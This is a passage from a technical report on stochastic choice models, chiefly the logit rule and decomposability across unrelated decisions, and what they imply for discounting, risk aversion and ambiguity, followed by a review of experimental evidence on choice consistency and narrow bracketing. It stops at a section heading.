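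Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues compare choices made with different amounts of deliberation time. They assume IIA for each amount of time and add a condition called intensity consistency. Under this condition, if ten seconds of thought shift the log-odds of a against b by more than those of c against d, a longer period must do so too. With continuity, these assumptions imply one utility function for all deliberation times, but λ can vary with the time available and a person can start with a bias towards some options. The varying λ conflicts with neutrality if two separate decisions have different deadlines, and the initial biases conflict with it if they differ between equally good options.

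In *On path independent stochastic choice*, Ahn, Echenique and Saito break a choice from one menu into smaller choices from parts of that menu, not into separate decisions. They show that a partial version of this path independence condition characterizes the Luce rule even when an analyst observes only the average choice.

The effort of paying attention provides a different kind of explanation. Matějka and McKay show in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that a person who gathers information optimally, given the effort it takes, follows a generalized logit rule. An option's weight in this rule depends on its actual payoff and on the person's prior beliefs. If the options looked equally good beforehand, this reduces to the ordinary logit rule. Otherwise, the person favours options that looked better beforehand, even when the actual payoffs are equal, which violates neutrality.

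Breitmoser objects that this result also depends on a specific formula, which makes the cost of information proportional to the reduction in Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The formula is less arbitrary if one cares about separate decisions. When a person's beliefs about two decisions are independent, this cost is lowest if they learn about each one separately, and it then equals the sum of the costs for each decision. If payoffs are also additive, it is optimal to treat the decisions separately, which explains why someone might satisfy decomposability.

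### The red bus and the blue bus

Decomposability implies IIA, so it faces the red bus and blue bus objection that Gérard Debreu raised against Luce in 1960. Under IIA, adding a second, identical bus lowers the probability of driving from a half to a third.

The objection still applies to the weaker theorem when outcomes are amounts of money. As Sandomirskiy and colleagues point out, IID on its own, unlike IIA, does not restrict menus that differ only because of a duplicate. But monotonicity requires equal probabilities for equal outcomes, so if the analyst records only how much each option is worth, all three probabilities are still one third.

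Merging duplicates solves the bus problem but violates IID. Under merging, the person first chooses among the distinct outcomes and then picks at random among the actions that lead to the chosen one. This violates IID because product menus contain duplicates of their own. In the two-question test, getting only the first question right and getting only the second right both pay $1. With λ = 1, merging these duplicates raises the probability of getting the first question right from 73.1% in isolation to 78.8% in the pair. An analyst who wants to treat the decisions separately therefore has to count actions with equal outcomes separately.

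A better solution is to describe the options in more detail. Suppose the outcome records car trips and bus trips separately, half of commuters care only about the car, and the other half care only about the bus. With a coefficient of 5 on the preferred kind of trip, adding the blue bus reduces the share who drive from 50% to just 49.5%. With a coefficient of 1, the share falls to 36.6%, because much of the variation now comes from noise, which gives each additional label another chance of being picked. Without noise, the shares would be exactly 50% for the car and 25% for each bus. That rule satisfies IID and monotonicity but violates continuity, since a tiny improvement to one bus would attract all the bus passengers.

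IID therefore avoids the objection when choices vary because people have different tastes for features that the analyst has recorded. It doesn't help with plain sums of money, where choices vary only because of noise. The mixed population in the first section satisfies IID, yet adding a second $10 option reduced the share choosing $20 from three quarters to two thirds.

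## What separate treatment of decisions implies for time, risk and ambiguity

The theorem for money doesn't cover delayed payments, lotteries or bets on an urn, because none of these is simply an amount of money. Sandomirskiy and colleagues extend it to outcomes of any kind. The analyst must first specify what a person ends up with after two unrelated decisions, and that specification determines which utility functions are possible. For time, risk and ambiguity, these functions all conflict with requirements that seemed reasonable earlier.

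### The general theorem

The notation x ∗ y means the combined result of getting outcome x from one decision and outcome y from another. For money, ∗ is addition. There must be an irrelevant outcome, such as zero dollars, that leaves any outcome it is combined with unchanged. Every action must also have a positive probability of being chosen.

If a rule also satisfies monotonicity, continuity and decomposability, it follows the logit rule

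log-odds of a against b = u(o(a)) − u(o(b)),

where o(a) is the outcome of action a, and u is a continuous utility function that adds up across decisions:

u(x ∗ y) = u(x) + u(y).

The formula has no separate λ because any positive multiple of an additive utility is also additive. For money, u(x) is λx.

The proof starts with the three choices used for money, which show that u is additive. The next step is to combine any menu of two actions, a and b, whose outcomes are x and y, with two separate choices, one between x and nothing and the other between y and nothing. Someone can end up with both x and y by picking a, declining the extra x and taking the extra y, or by picking b, taking the extra x and declining the extra y. If the order in which outcomes are combined doesn't matter, these two sequences are equally likely, and solving for the odds of a against b gives the logit formula.

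The result depends on how outcomes combine. Suppose one decision multiplies a person's savings by 1.1 and another by 1.2, for a combined factor of 1.32. The irrelevant outcome is then 1, and the only continuous utilities that add across decisions are multiples of the logarithm. The log-odds of choosing one option over another therefore depend on the ratio of their growth factors. This means the ratio rule satisfies decomposability for growth factors, although it violates it for sums of money.

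### Payments over time

A payment stream lists the amount a person receives at each date. Two unrelated streams combine by adding the amounts date by date, and the only continuous utilities that add up are weighted sums:

u(x) = Σ β(t) × x(t).

This follows from the result for money. A stream combines several single payments, so its utility is the sum of theirs, and the utility of a payment at any given date must be proportional to its amount. Monotonicity rules out negative weights β(t). With λ = β(0) and D(t) = β(t)/β(0), the formula is the discounted logit with linear utility. Separate treatment doesn't determine the shape of D, which can be geometric, hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic, or can give later payments more weight than earlier ones.

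The theorem therefore favours the discounted logit over the discounted Luce rule. However, Pennesi showed that the discounted logit can fit weakly stationary choices only if there is no discounting, and the theorem implies that no other rule with separate treatment can combine discounting and weak stationarity either.

For example, suppose a person with λ = 0.1 per dollar is equally likely to choose $10 today or $20 in three years. Separate treatment links mistakes to what a payment is worth today, so the person must choose the delayed $20 over nothing as often as the immediate $10 over nothing, which is 73.1% of the time. Weak stationarity links mistakes to the amount, so it requires the person to choose the delayed $20 over nothing as often as an immediate $20 over nothing, which is 88.1% of the time.

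Letting the weights vary at random, as IID allows, doesn't remove the conflict. If β(t) is never above β(0), then in every draw the person is no more likely to choose $20 over $10 at date t than today. The average probability can then be the same at both dates only if the person practically never discounts. If the person does discount and the averages are still equal, some draws must give more weight to the later date, which means that the person sometimes prefers to receive the same sum later.

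A weaker kind of stationarity still holds. Under geometric discounting, delaying both options equally never changes the sign of the log-odds, so an analyst who cares only about the majority choice can keep both discounting and separate treatment.

The discounted Luce rule would pass the test if outcomes combined like successive investments, whose growth factors multiply and whose durations add up. A continuous additive utility would then have the form λ × ln(growth factor) − ρ × duration, where ρ measures impatience. The log-odds of choosing one investment over another of equal length would not depend on that length, so weak stationarity would hold. But separate rewards don't combine this way, since $20 in one year and $10 in two years do not amount to $200 in three years.

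### Bets on unknown odds

An act lists a payoff for each state of the world, and two acts combine by adding their payoffs state by state. The additive utilities are again weighted sums, this time over states. If λ is the sum of the weights and p(θ) is the share of state θ, then

u(x) = λ × Σ p(θ) × x(θ).

The person therefore chooses by expected payoff under a single belief. Weights of 0.06 on red and 0.04 on black, for example, mean a λ of 0.1 and a 60% belief in red. The theorem derives this belief from behaviour instead of assuming it.

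Treating decisions separately rules out ambiguity aversion. Suppose a person considers every probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7 possible and values each act by its lowest expected payoff, as in maxmin. A bet that pays $10 on red is worth $3, and so is a bet that pays $10 on black. The two bets hedge each other, since together they pay $10 whatever the colour, so the combination is worth $10 instead of the $6 given by adding their separate values.

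This also affects choice probabilities. Suppose each bet costs $4 and λ is 0.5 per dollar. A person offered only the red bet has a net value of −$1 for it and buys it 37.8% of the time. When both bets are available, buying both guarantees a $2 profit. Logit on maxmin values gives a 67.4% probability of buying the red bet, while IID requires it to stay at 37.8%. A person who obeyed decomposability would buy both bets only 14.3% of the time and usually miss the certain profit. Violating separate treatment is sensible here because the two bets hedge each other.

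A random belief does not produce the Ellsberg pattern either. Under any single belief, the probabilities of choosing the known urn when betting on red and when betting on black add up to one, so their averages over random beliefs do too.

Some ambiguity aversion survives if separate treatment applies only to decisions that can't hedge each other. Choquet expected utility, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1989, replaces the belief with a capacity ν, whose weights on red and black need not add up to one. With utility linear in money, an act that pays more on red than on black has the value

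payoff on black + ν(red) × (payoff on red − payoff on black).

If ν is 0.3 for each colour, Choquet values equal the maxmin values in the example. Choquet values add up for comonotonic acts, meaning acts that never rank two states in opposite ways. For example, a $10 bet on red is worth $3, a $6 bet on red is worth $1.80, and the two together are worth $4.80. Logit on Choquet values therefore treats two decisions separately whenever every outcome of one is comonotonic with every outcome of the other. This includes any decision about sure sums, but not a bet on red alongside a bet on black.

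Maxmin values also add up when the bets concern different urns and the person considers every combination of the two urns' probabilities possible. Both bets' worst cases can then occur at once, so two bets worth $3 each are worth $6 together. The conflict with ambiguity aversion therefore arises when bets share uncertainty, and an analyst who studies unrelated events may never encounter it.

### Lotteries that resolve independently

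In the third case, the analyst describes a lottery only by its prizes and their probabilities. Two independent lotteries combine into a single lottery over their total prize. For example, two coin tosses that each pay $10 or nothing combine into a lottery that pays nothing a quarter of the time, $10 half the time and $20 a quarter of the time. An additive utility must give this combined lottery twice the value of one toss.

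The quantities that add up in this way are called cumulants. They come from the function

ln E[e^(sX)] = κ₁s + κ₂s²/2 + κ₃s³/6 + …,

where X is the payoff, E denotes an average over its distribution, and the coefficients κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on are the cumulants. For independent payoffs X and Y, the average of e^(sX) × e^(sY) is the product of the two averages. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so every cumulant of X + Y is the sum of those of X and Y. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which measures how lopsided the lottery is. In their 2023 paper, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz derived logit choice with a weighted sum of cumulants as the utility.

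The simplest version with risk aversion is mean-variance utility:

u(X) = λ × [mean − c × variance].

If c is 0.05, a coin toss for $10 has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it is worth $3.75. Two independent tosses are worth $7.50.

The model has a serious problem with larger prizes, because it can favor a dominated option. An even chance of $0 or $100 has a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,500, so its value is 50 − 125 = −75. With λ = 0.1, the person would choose $0 for sure over this lottery 99.9% of the time, even though the lottery never pays less than $0 and sometimes pays more.

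A smaller c only moves the problem to larger stakes. A coin toss for m dollars has a negative value once m exceeds 2/c, which is $40 when c is 0.05 and $2,000 when c is 0.001. Adding finitely many more cumulants doesn't help. To respect dominance, a utility must give every lottery a value between its worst and best prizes. Multiplying all prizes by k multiplies these limits by k, but it multiplies the variance by k² and the third cumulant by k³. At large enough stakes, the highest cumulant in the formula pushes the value outside the limits. The only finite sum of cumulants that respects dominance is a multiple of the mean.

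In the 2026 version, Sandomirskiy and colleagues apply this case to normally distributed payoffs, where means and variances add up and fully describe each lottery. Dominance isn't a problem there, because neither of two normal distributions with different variances dominates the other. The wider one has a higher chance of both extremely good and extremely bad results. A normal payoff with the same mean and variance as the $100 coin toss loses money about 16% of the time, so a cautious person could reasonably turn it down.

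### Additive utilities that respect dominance

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, work out which values for lotteries with bounded prizes add up across independent lotteries and also respect dominance. They require a sure sum to be worth its own amount. The median respects dominance but isn't additive, and the variance is additive but doesn't respect dominance. The mean satisfies both conditions, and so does the certainty equivalent of someone with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA):

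K_a(X) = (1/a) × ln E[e^(aX)],

where −a is the coefficient of risk aversion. K_a approaches the mean as a approaches zero, the worst prize as a falls without limit, and the best prize as a rises without limit. Mu and colleagues prove that every value satisfying their conditions is a weighted average of these K_a, including the three limiting cases.

The CARA certainty equivalent uses all the cumulants, and its first two terms are the mean plus a/2 times the variance. Mean-variance utility with c = 0.05 therefore approximates CARA with a risk aversion of 0.1 (a = −0.1). For a coin toss between $0 and $2, both give $0.95. For a toss between $0 and $100, CARA gives $6.93, while mean-variance utility gives −$75.

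The proof relies on pairs of lotteries in which neither dominates the other at first. For example, X pays $1 with probability one third and otherwise nothing, and Y is equally likely to be any amount from −$0.60 to $0.40. X doesn't dominate Y, because the chance of ending up with nothing or less is 67% for X and 60% for Y. But if we add to both lotteries an independent coin toss that wins or loses 20 cents, the new X dominates the new Y. An additive value adds the same amount for the coin toss in both cases, so it must also rank the original X at least as high as the original Y.

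Mu and colleagues prove that a suitable independent risk exists whenever K_a is higher for X than for Y at every a, including the limits. Any value that is additive and respects dominance must therefore also be higher for X than for Y in that case. A further argument shows that such a value must be a weighted average of the K_a.

Together with the general theorem, this gives a logit rule for independent lotteries:

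log-odds of X against Y = λ × [Φ(X) − Φ(Y)],

where Φ is one of these weighted averages. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, derive the same formula for games, where each action leads to a lottery because the other players may randomise. Their requirement is weaker than decomposability. When people play two unrelated games at once, independent play must be one of the model's predictions, but it need not be the only one. They also assume that players choose dominated payoff distributions less often and that the players' names don't matter. Players then either follow this logit rule or always choose an action with the highest Φ, using the same Φ in every game.

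### Keeping risk aversion

These results imply that CARA utility has to enter a logit model through certainty equivalents. With a risk aversion of 0.1, adding a sure $10 to both options multiplies the difference in expected CARA utility by e^(−1), or 0.37. If the analyst applies logit to expected utility, log-odds of 1 therefore fall to 0.37. Both certainty equivalents rise by $10, so applying logit to them leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Logit on certainty equivalents also met Keffert and Schweizer's requirement for comparing people only under CARA.

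CARA has implausible implications when stakes vary widely. Someone with a risk aversion of 0.01 values a coin toss between $0 and $100 at $38, but a coin toss between $0 and $1 million at only $69. Averaging certainty equivalents helps. With equal weights on the mean and this CARA value, the two coin tosses are worth $44 and about $250,035. The average is still additive across independent lotteries, but it isn't an expected utility. It also differs from random coefficients logit, which averages choice probabilities instead of certainty equivalents within one person's valuation.

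Sandomirskiy and colleagues reduce the possible averages to a simpler family by adding a condition on scale. If everyone playing uniformly at random is a solution of a game, it must remain a solution when all payoffs shrink in the same proportion. When every action also has a positive probability, players must follow a logit rule whose utility is a weighted sum of the worst, mean and best payoffs.

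This family can explain a version of the Allais paradox. The first choice is between a sure $10 and a lottery that pays $10 with probability 89%, $11 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $11. It differs from the first only in replacing the 89% chance of $10 that both options share with an 89% chance of nothing. Many people choose the sure $10 in the first choice and the chance of $11 in the second. Logit on expected utility can't produce this reversal, because the difference in expected utility is the same in both choices.

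Suppose instead that the weights are 0.1 on the worst prize, 0.8 on the mean and 0.1 on the best prize, with λ = 1 per dollar. In the first choice, the sure $10 is worth $10 and the lottery is worth $9.10, so the person chooses the sure $10 71.1% of the time. In the second choice, the chance of $10 is worth $1.88 and the chance of $11 is worth $1.98, so the person chooses the chance of $11 52.5% of the time.

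The same formula describes a form of ambiguity aversion. Sandomirskiy and colleagues show that it is equivalent to alpha-maxmin for someone who partly trusts the stated probabilities. The weights in the example correspond to someone who allows a 20% chance that the probabilities are completely different from those stated, and who weights the best and worst cases equally.

But this family gives extreme prizes their full weight however unlikely they are. With the weights above, a one-in-a-billion chance of $1 million is worth about $100,000. Finite CARA coefficients are therefore a better choice when an experiment includes rare prizes.

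### Consistent risk attitudes across decisions

The logit formula uses the same Φ for every independent decision. Mu and colleagues give another reason for this, using an example in which two employees of a bank make unrelated decisions and the bank wants to avoid a dominated total.

Suppose the first employee chooses a coin toss between $0 and $100 over a sure $45, while the second chooses a sure $40 over an independent coin toss of the same kind. The bank then receives $40 plus a coin toss. If both had chosen the other option, it would have received $45 plus a coin toss, which is clearly better. Mu and colleagues prove that, if preferences are continuous and favour more money, the employees avoid such outcomes in all independent decisions exactly when both maximise the same monotone additive statistic. The argument also applies to one person whose risk attitude changes between decisions.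 However, it concerns deterministic choices, so it supports using one Φ but gives no reason for or against using one λ.

A similar result applies to rewards that arrive at random dates. Mu and colleagues require that adding the same independent delay to two such rewards never changes which one a person prefers. With continuity and a preference for larger and earlier rewards, the value of a reward x at random date T is then

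u(x) × e^(−rΦ(T)),

where r is the discount rate and Φ(T) is the certain delay that the person considers as good as the random one. Ordinary expected discounted utility is a special case, and it implies that people like uncertainty about dates. With a discount factor of 0.8 per year, an even chance of receiving a reward now or in 20 years is as good as a certain delay of about 3.1 years, although the average delay is ten years.

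With other choices of Φ, people can dislike uncertain dates, or like them in some cases and dislike them in others. Mu and colleagues cite an experiment by DeJarnette and colleagues in which 84.7% of participants showed this mixed pattern. Applying logit to the logarithm of the value gives a discounted Luce rule, which still conflicts with separate treatment of payment streams even when it describes attitudes to uncertain dates better.

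### Writing a lottery as an act

Separate treatment allows risk aversion for independent lotteries but not for acts. This is a problem for a single model, because some options belong to both domains. A payment of $100 if a fair coin lands heads is both a lottery with known odds and an act with two states, so the model has to assign it the same utility under either description.

A second bet pays $100 if the same coin lands tails. As lotteries, the two bets are identical, so they have the same utility. As acts, they combine into a sure $100, which has a utility of 100λ. If utility adds up for these two bets, each must have a utility of 50λ, the same as a sure $50, so the person is risk-neutral.

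The argument works for any set of prizes. Suppose an urn contains ten numbered balls, and a lottery pays a prize for each number. Shifting every prize to the next number, with the last prize moving to the first number, gives another version of the lottery, and repeating the shift gives ten versions in all. They have the same distribution, so they have the same utility. Someone who holds all ten receives the sum of the prizes whichever ball is drawn. Each version must therefore be worth one tenth of that sum, which is the lottery's mean. With more balls, the argument covers all rational probabilities, and respect for dominance extends it to irrational ones.

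Sandomirskiy and colleagues prove this result for statistics that respect dominance, and Mu and colleagues describe it as well known, citing de Finetti. Requiring additivity for correlated payoffs rules out the variance term because the variance of a total also depends on how the payoffs move together. Under mean-variance utility with c = 0.01, the bets on heads and tails are worth $25 each but $100 together.

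A model of all three domains can now describe an option by what it pays at each date t in each state θ. Additivity gives a separate weight β(t, θ) to each of these payments. If the relative weights of the states are the same at every date, the log-odds are

λ × [expected present value of x − expected present value of y],

with one belief and one discount function. Additivity doesn't guarantee this common belief. With three dates and two states, it allows six independent weights, while λ, two discount factors and one probability make only four parameters. An analyst who wants the simpler formula has to assume that the person's belief about the states doesn't depend on when the payment arrives.

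This rule covers every option with one λ, but it excludes risk aversion and ambiguity aversion, and any discounting violates weak stationarity. The analyst can keep risk aversion by requiring separate treatment only when risks are independent. This narrower requirement seems easier to defend, since a person has good reason to consider two bets together when one offsets the other. But the analyst then needs to know which decisions depend on the same events, and a record of each lottery's prizes and probabilities doesn't include that.

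### Wealth effects and outcomes measured in utility

Suppose someone can win $110 or lose $100 on a coin toss. With logarithmic utility of total wealth, accepting the bet makes them better off only if their wealth is above $1,100. Separate treatment rules out any such threshold, because with utility linear in money, a sure sum added to every outcome cancels out of the log-odds. The person must be as likely to accept the bet with $1,000 as with $1 million.

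This is also true of the risk-averse additive values, because Φ(X + w) equals Φ(X) + w. An independent background risk cancels out in the same way. Analysts often find this useful because they rarely know a household's wealth or all the other risks it faces.

A weaker requirement allows wealth effects. Mu and colleagues consider people whose preferences don't change when they face an added independent risk with mean zero, but may change when they receive a sure sum. For sufficiently risk-averse people, the value of a lottery is then v(mean) plus a weighted average of CARA certainty equivalents, where v never falls as the mean rises. If v becomes steeper at higher amounts, a wealthier person gives more weight to the average payoff and accepts more risk. A logit rule based on this value would satisfy separate treatment only where v is linear. Elsewhere, the analyst would again have to include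 the person's other income in the menu.

Measuring outcomes in utility instead of money can allow more curvature. Sandomirskiy and colleagues start with a person's ranking of physical outcomes and assume that adding the same outcome to two others never changes how the person ranks them. Together with continuity, this implies a utility function that adds up when outcomes are combined and is unique apart from its unit. The logit rule applies to this utility, which need not be linear in the amount of any good. For example, the utility of a meal tonight might add to the utility of a concert next month, even if doubling the size of the meal doesn't double its utility.

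This doesn't restore curved utility for cash that goes into the same bank account. Suppose an analyst uses the square root of each payment as its utility. Then $16 from one decision and $9 from another have a total utility of 4 + 3 = 7, while $25 from the first and nothing from the second have a total utility of 5. The model predicts the person prefers the first combination, although both add $25 to the account. That might make sense if the person spends each payment separately, but not if only the total matters.

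Using utility also makes separate treatment harder to test, because the experimenter must first estimate how much each outcome is worth to the person. An apparent violation may only mean that the estimate was wrong. The assumption about rankings is easier to check directly. It fails for two concerts on the same evening, because someone who would otherwise choose the second concert over a meal the next day may prefer the meal if they already have a ticket to the first.

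## Evidence on whether people meet these requirements

The last two sections assumed that people treat unrelated decisions separately. Only experiments can show whether they do, whether one λ can describe a person's choices between lotteries, delayed rewards and ambiguous bets, and whether equal differences in value are equally easy to see. Few studies compare one person's λ across tasks, so most of the evidence is indirect.

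### Consistency in the laboratory and the supermarket

If one λ applies in every setting, people who choose consistently in one setting should do so in others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had records of 6,144 people who bought both meat and vegetables in 24 consecutive months, and 1,055 of these people also took part in an experiment. Each participant divided 100 tokens between two accounts 22 times. The accounts converted tokens into cash at different rates, and only one account, picked at random with equal probability, paid out.

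Their main measure of consistency is the critical cost efficiency index. Suppose a token is worth $1 in account A and 50 cents in account B, and a participant puts 20 tokens in A and 80 in B, which gives $20 in A and $40 in B. In a later decision the rates are reversed, and the participant puts 80 tokens in A and 20 in B, which gives $40 in A and $20 in B. Each time, the participant could have had the other combination for 80 of the 100 tokens. No utility function that increases with money can explain both choices, and the index for this pair is 0.8. A score of 1 means that some such function explains every choice.

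Scores in the experiment did not correlate with scores in the supermarket, and three other indices gave the same result. To find out whether the setting or the type of decision was responsible, Chen and colleagues gave another 302 customers three experimental tasks: the same risk task, one about sharing with someone else, and one about food. Scores were moderately correlated across the three tasks, most strongly between risk and sharing.

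The supermarket scores generally had low correlations with each other, both across meat, vegetables, fruit and snacks (822 customers) and across different periods from 2018 to 2021 (938 customers). The lack of correlation between laboratory and supermarket may therefore arise partly because the scores measure little that is stable about a shopper.

Chen and colleagues calculated a rank correlation of 0.51 between people's scores for risky choices and their scores for choices over time, using data that Kim and colleagues published in 2018. This is the figure closest to this report's question.

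### Why a consistency score is not λ

A participant who puts 50 tokens in each account every time, without looking at the rates, gets a perfect score of 1. Someone who maximises expected utility with a logarithmic utility function would make the same choices, so the index doesn't distinguish careful optimisation from a rule of thumb. A person who chooses at random (λ = 0) also scores 1 if, of any two sets of affordable combinations, one contains the other, because no choice can then be inconsistent.

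Changing tastes also lower the consistency score. A shopper who wants more vegetables in summer may choose with perfect consistency within each month and still look inconsistent over two years. Chen and colleagues found that season, time of day and discounts affected consistency in the supermarket. When they made stronger assumptions about preferences, or measured how well an estimated utility function fitted, the correlations within the supermarket data rose.

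The correlation of 0.51 suggests that carefulness carries over between risk and time, but it doesn't show that the same λ describes both. Even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't show this, because people would rank in the same order on both tasks if everyone's λ for delayed rewards were half their λ for lotteries, in the same unit.

### Fitting one model to lotteries and delayed rewards

Luckman, Donkin and Newell (2015), in *Exploring the Concept of Utility*, tested the shared parameters directly. Their 101 participants chose between a sure $50 and a chance of a larger sum, and between $50 now and a larger sum later. The larger sum ranged from $55 to $1,000. After each answer, the computer adjusted the probability or the delay to approach the point where the participant was indifferent between the two options.

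Luckman and colleagues used a logit rule on differences in value, with utility equal to m^a. A hyperbolic function discounted delayed sums, and a weighting function transformed the probabilities. Their common model used the same a and λ for delayed and risky choices, so it gave the same choice probabilities for sure, immediate sums in both domains. Their separate model used a different a and λ for each domain.

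On a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, the common model was better for 10 of 21 participants in the first experiment, 10 of 20 in the second and 36 of 60 in the third. For most people one model was clearly better than the other, so the roughly even split isn't due only to weak data. Two intermediate models, which shared either the utility function or λ but not both, were the best of the four for only 12 and 15 people.

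In the separate model, the average a was 0.37 for lotteries and 0.57 for delayed rewards, so doubling a sum raised its utility by 29% for lotteries and 48% for delayed rewards. Both increases are well below the 100% that linear utility implies, which is a problem for the many delay-discounting studies that assume linear utility.

A 2018 study by the same team favoured a single model for most participants. Fidanoski, Dixit and Ortmann (2025), in *Risky Intertemporal Choices Have A Common Value Function*, repeated it with new participants, paying some a flat amount and others an amount that depended on one randomly chosen answer. For individuals, the evidence favoured one utility function with a separate choice function for each domain. This result did not depend on the method of payment, but it was sensitive to the prior distributions in the Bayesian analysis.

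If Fidanoski and colleagues are right, a single λ is not enough, and the two choice functions violate the shared-options requirement unless λ depends on the delays and probabilities in the menu. But simulations by Olschewski and colleagues showed that λ is the parameter these experiments measure worst, so a difference between two fitted values of λ is weaker evidence than a difference in fitted utility.

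A harder test for any common model is a choice between a lottery and a delayed payment. In his doctoral thesis, *Choosing to gamble and/or wait*, Luckman asked participants to choose between a risky option and a delayed one that they had earlier indicated were worth the same. A logit rule on values predicts an even split for any λ, but participants tended to choose the delayed option. They may not compare values at all, or their earlier answers may not have measured the values accurately.

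In another chapter, the common model again did better than separate ones. But among the thesis's models of options that are both risky and delayed, the one that did best has people compare amounts with amounts, probabilities with probabilities and delays with delays. Luckman, Donkin and Newell reached the same conclusion in a paper in *Psychological Review*, using almost 4,000 individual choices. Making an option certain had a different effect from making it immediate, and models that translate risk into delay, or delay into risk, could not predict this difference. In a model that compares attributes, no single λ multiplies a difference in overall value.

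### Ambiguous delays and ambiguous odds

Fewer studies link ambiguity to time or risk. Guo, Ikink and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity preferences in intertemporal and risky choice*, asked 1,128 students to choose between €5 now and a larger sum that was either delayed or uncertain. In some trials the students knew only a range, such as a wait of 50 to 150 days or a 25% to 75% chance of winning. The midpoint of the range was always 100 days or 50%.

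Among the 1,092 people who passed the attention checks, those who disliked ambiguous delays more also tended to dislike ambiguous odds more. The correlation was 0.28, so one attitude accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other.

Some of this correlation may reflect how precisely people choose rather than how much they dislike ambiguity. Guo and colleagues measured each attitude by a coefficient in a logistic regression, and doubling a person's λ doubles all of that person's coefficients. If two people dislike ambiguity equally but one chooses more precisely, the more precise one will appear more averse in both domains. A λ shared across the domains could therefore produce a positive correlation even if the two attitudes were unrelated.

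Guo and colleagues also compared models of how people reach a decision, using the 669 participants with clean enough response times. A model that combines everything about each option into a single value best explained aversion to ambiguous odds, while a model that compares attributes separately better explained aversion to ambiguous delays. So the fitted formula may have to change between domains, in which case a common λ would not have the same meaning in both.

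### Twenty copies of one choice

Most experiments repeat a question after a pause, during which a person may forget the earlier answer or change their mind. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen, in *Stable Randomization*, instead showed participants twenty copies of the same choice at once, in games as well as individual decisions. People who mixed their answers in one domain tended to do so in others, and a sizable fraction mixed in every domain. Some mixed even when one option was stochastically dominant, meaning it offered better odds of a good payoff.

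These results are evidence for a stable personal tendency to randomise. They also help show where the randomness comes from. If a person draws a taste once and applies it to every copy, all twenty answers will be the same. If each answer is independent and one option has a probability of 70%, as decomposability allows, the chance of twenty identical answers is less than one in a thousand. A person would have to choose the favoured option 96.6% of the time to have an even chance of giving twenty identical answers.

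But mixing on one screen may be deliberate, whereas the logit rule usually represents errors or changing tastes. When participants' mixing included a dominated option, Agranov and colleagues could change it for some of them with an intervention, which suggests that part of the mixing was a mistake. They also found that their results were inconsistent with most models in which people prefer to randomise. A λ estimated from choices on one screen might not predict how often the same person would reverse a choice a week later.

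### Two decisions at once

Psychologists and economists call it narrow bracketing when a person makes each of several decisions as if it were the only one. This is close to what independence of irrelevant decisions (IID) requires. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to make two hypothetical decisions together:

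- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

In the first decision, 84% took the sure gain, and in the second, 87% took the gamble. Together, the two popular choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. Yet 73% of people chose the worse combination and 3% chose the better one.

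Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker proved in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009) that anyone who decides one question at a time and doesn't have constant absolute risk aversion can make a dominated combination of choices. They also found such combinations in the laboratory and in a large survey.

However, failing to consider the total doesn't prove that a person considers each decision completely separately (narrow bracketing). Andrew Ellis and David Freeman (2024) tested for both in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*. Participants made several decisions at once about risky portfolios, about sharing, or about shopping with payoffs that the experimenters had set. Between 40% and 43% were fully consistent with narrow bracketing, and between 0% and 16% with considering the total. After an adjustment for how much behaviour each model allows, narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants,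 considering the total 13%, and something in between 6%.

This is the best support for IID in the experimental literature discussed here, but it is indirect because IID concerns how often people choose each option. A direct test would give some people a decision alone and others the same decision alongside an unrelated one, then compare how often each group chose each option.

In Tversky and Kahneman's data, 73% of people gave the popular answer to both decisions, which is the rate expected if the two decisions were independent (0.84 × 0.87 = 73%). But the choices violate the logit rule for independent lotteries from the previous section. The gamble in the second decision is the gamble in the first minus $1,000, so if an additive value makes the first gamble worth G dollars, it makes the second worth G − 1,000. The log-odds of gambling are then λ(G − 240) in the first decision and λ(G − 250)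 in the second. People should therefore gamble at least as often in the first as in the second, even if λ and attitudes to risk vary at random, but 16% gambled in the first and 87% in the second.

The conflict arises because the theorems describe a menu only by its total outcomes, so a sure loss of $750 is the same whether it stands alone or results from several payments. Narrow bracketers respond to the separate payments the experimenter presents, and many treat gains and losses differently. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another group only the two combined gambles, everyone chose the better one. People can therefore treat decisions separately and still violate the monotonicity condition that turns separate treatment into a logit rule.

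### The same choice alone and in a list

An analyst who applies an ω or λ from a price list to a single choice assumes that people would choose the same way in each row if it were presented alone. Price lists don't test IID, though, because usually only one row counts for payment and the payoffs from different rows are never added together.

Several experiments have found that people choose the safer option more often when a choice stands alone than when it is part of a list. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, argue that this gap need not mean preferences have changed. Suppose a person values a safe option at $2 more than a lottery. They choose the safe option 73.1% of the time in a single choice, if λ is 0.5 per dollar there, and 62.2% of the time in a list, if λ is 0.25. Stable preferences require only that both percentages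 are on the same side of 50%.

The data cover 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent papers. In 70% to 80% of these experiments, people looked more cautious when choosing directly than when giving valuations, including through price lists. Yet under the strongest assumptions about noise and differences between people, only 20% of the older experiments and 12% of the newer ones were statistically incompatible with stable preferences.

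Data that link each person's choices to their own valuations allow a stricter test. Assuming normally distributed preferences and noise, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Choices were more cautious than valuations in roughly half of the groups and less cautious in the rest, so a single correction for lists would not work. Their analysis also appears to contradict the assumption that the two methods are equally noisy. If they are not, λ depends on the method of measurement even within one domain.

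### When equal differences are not equally easy to see

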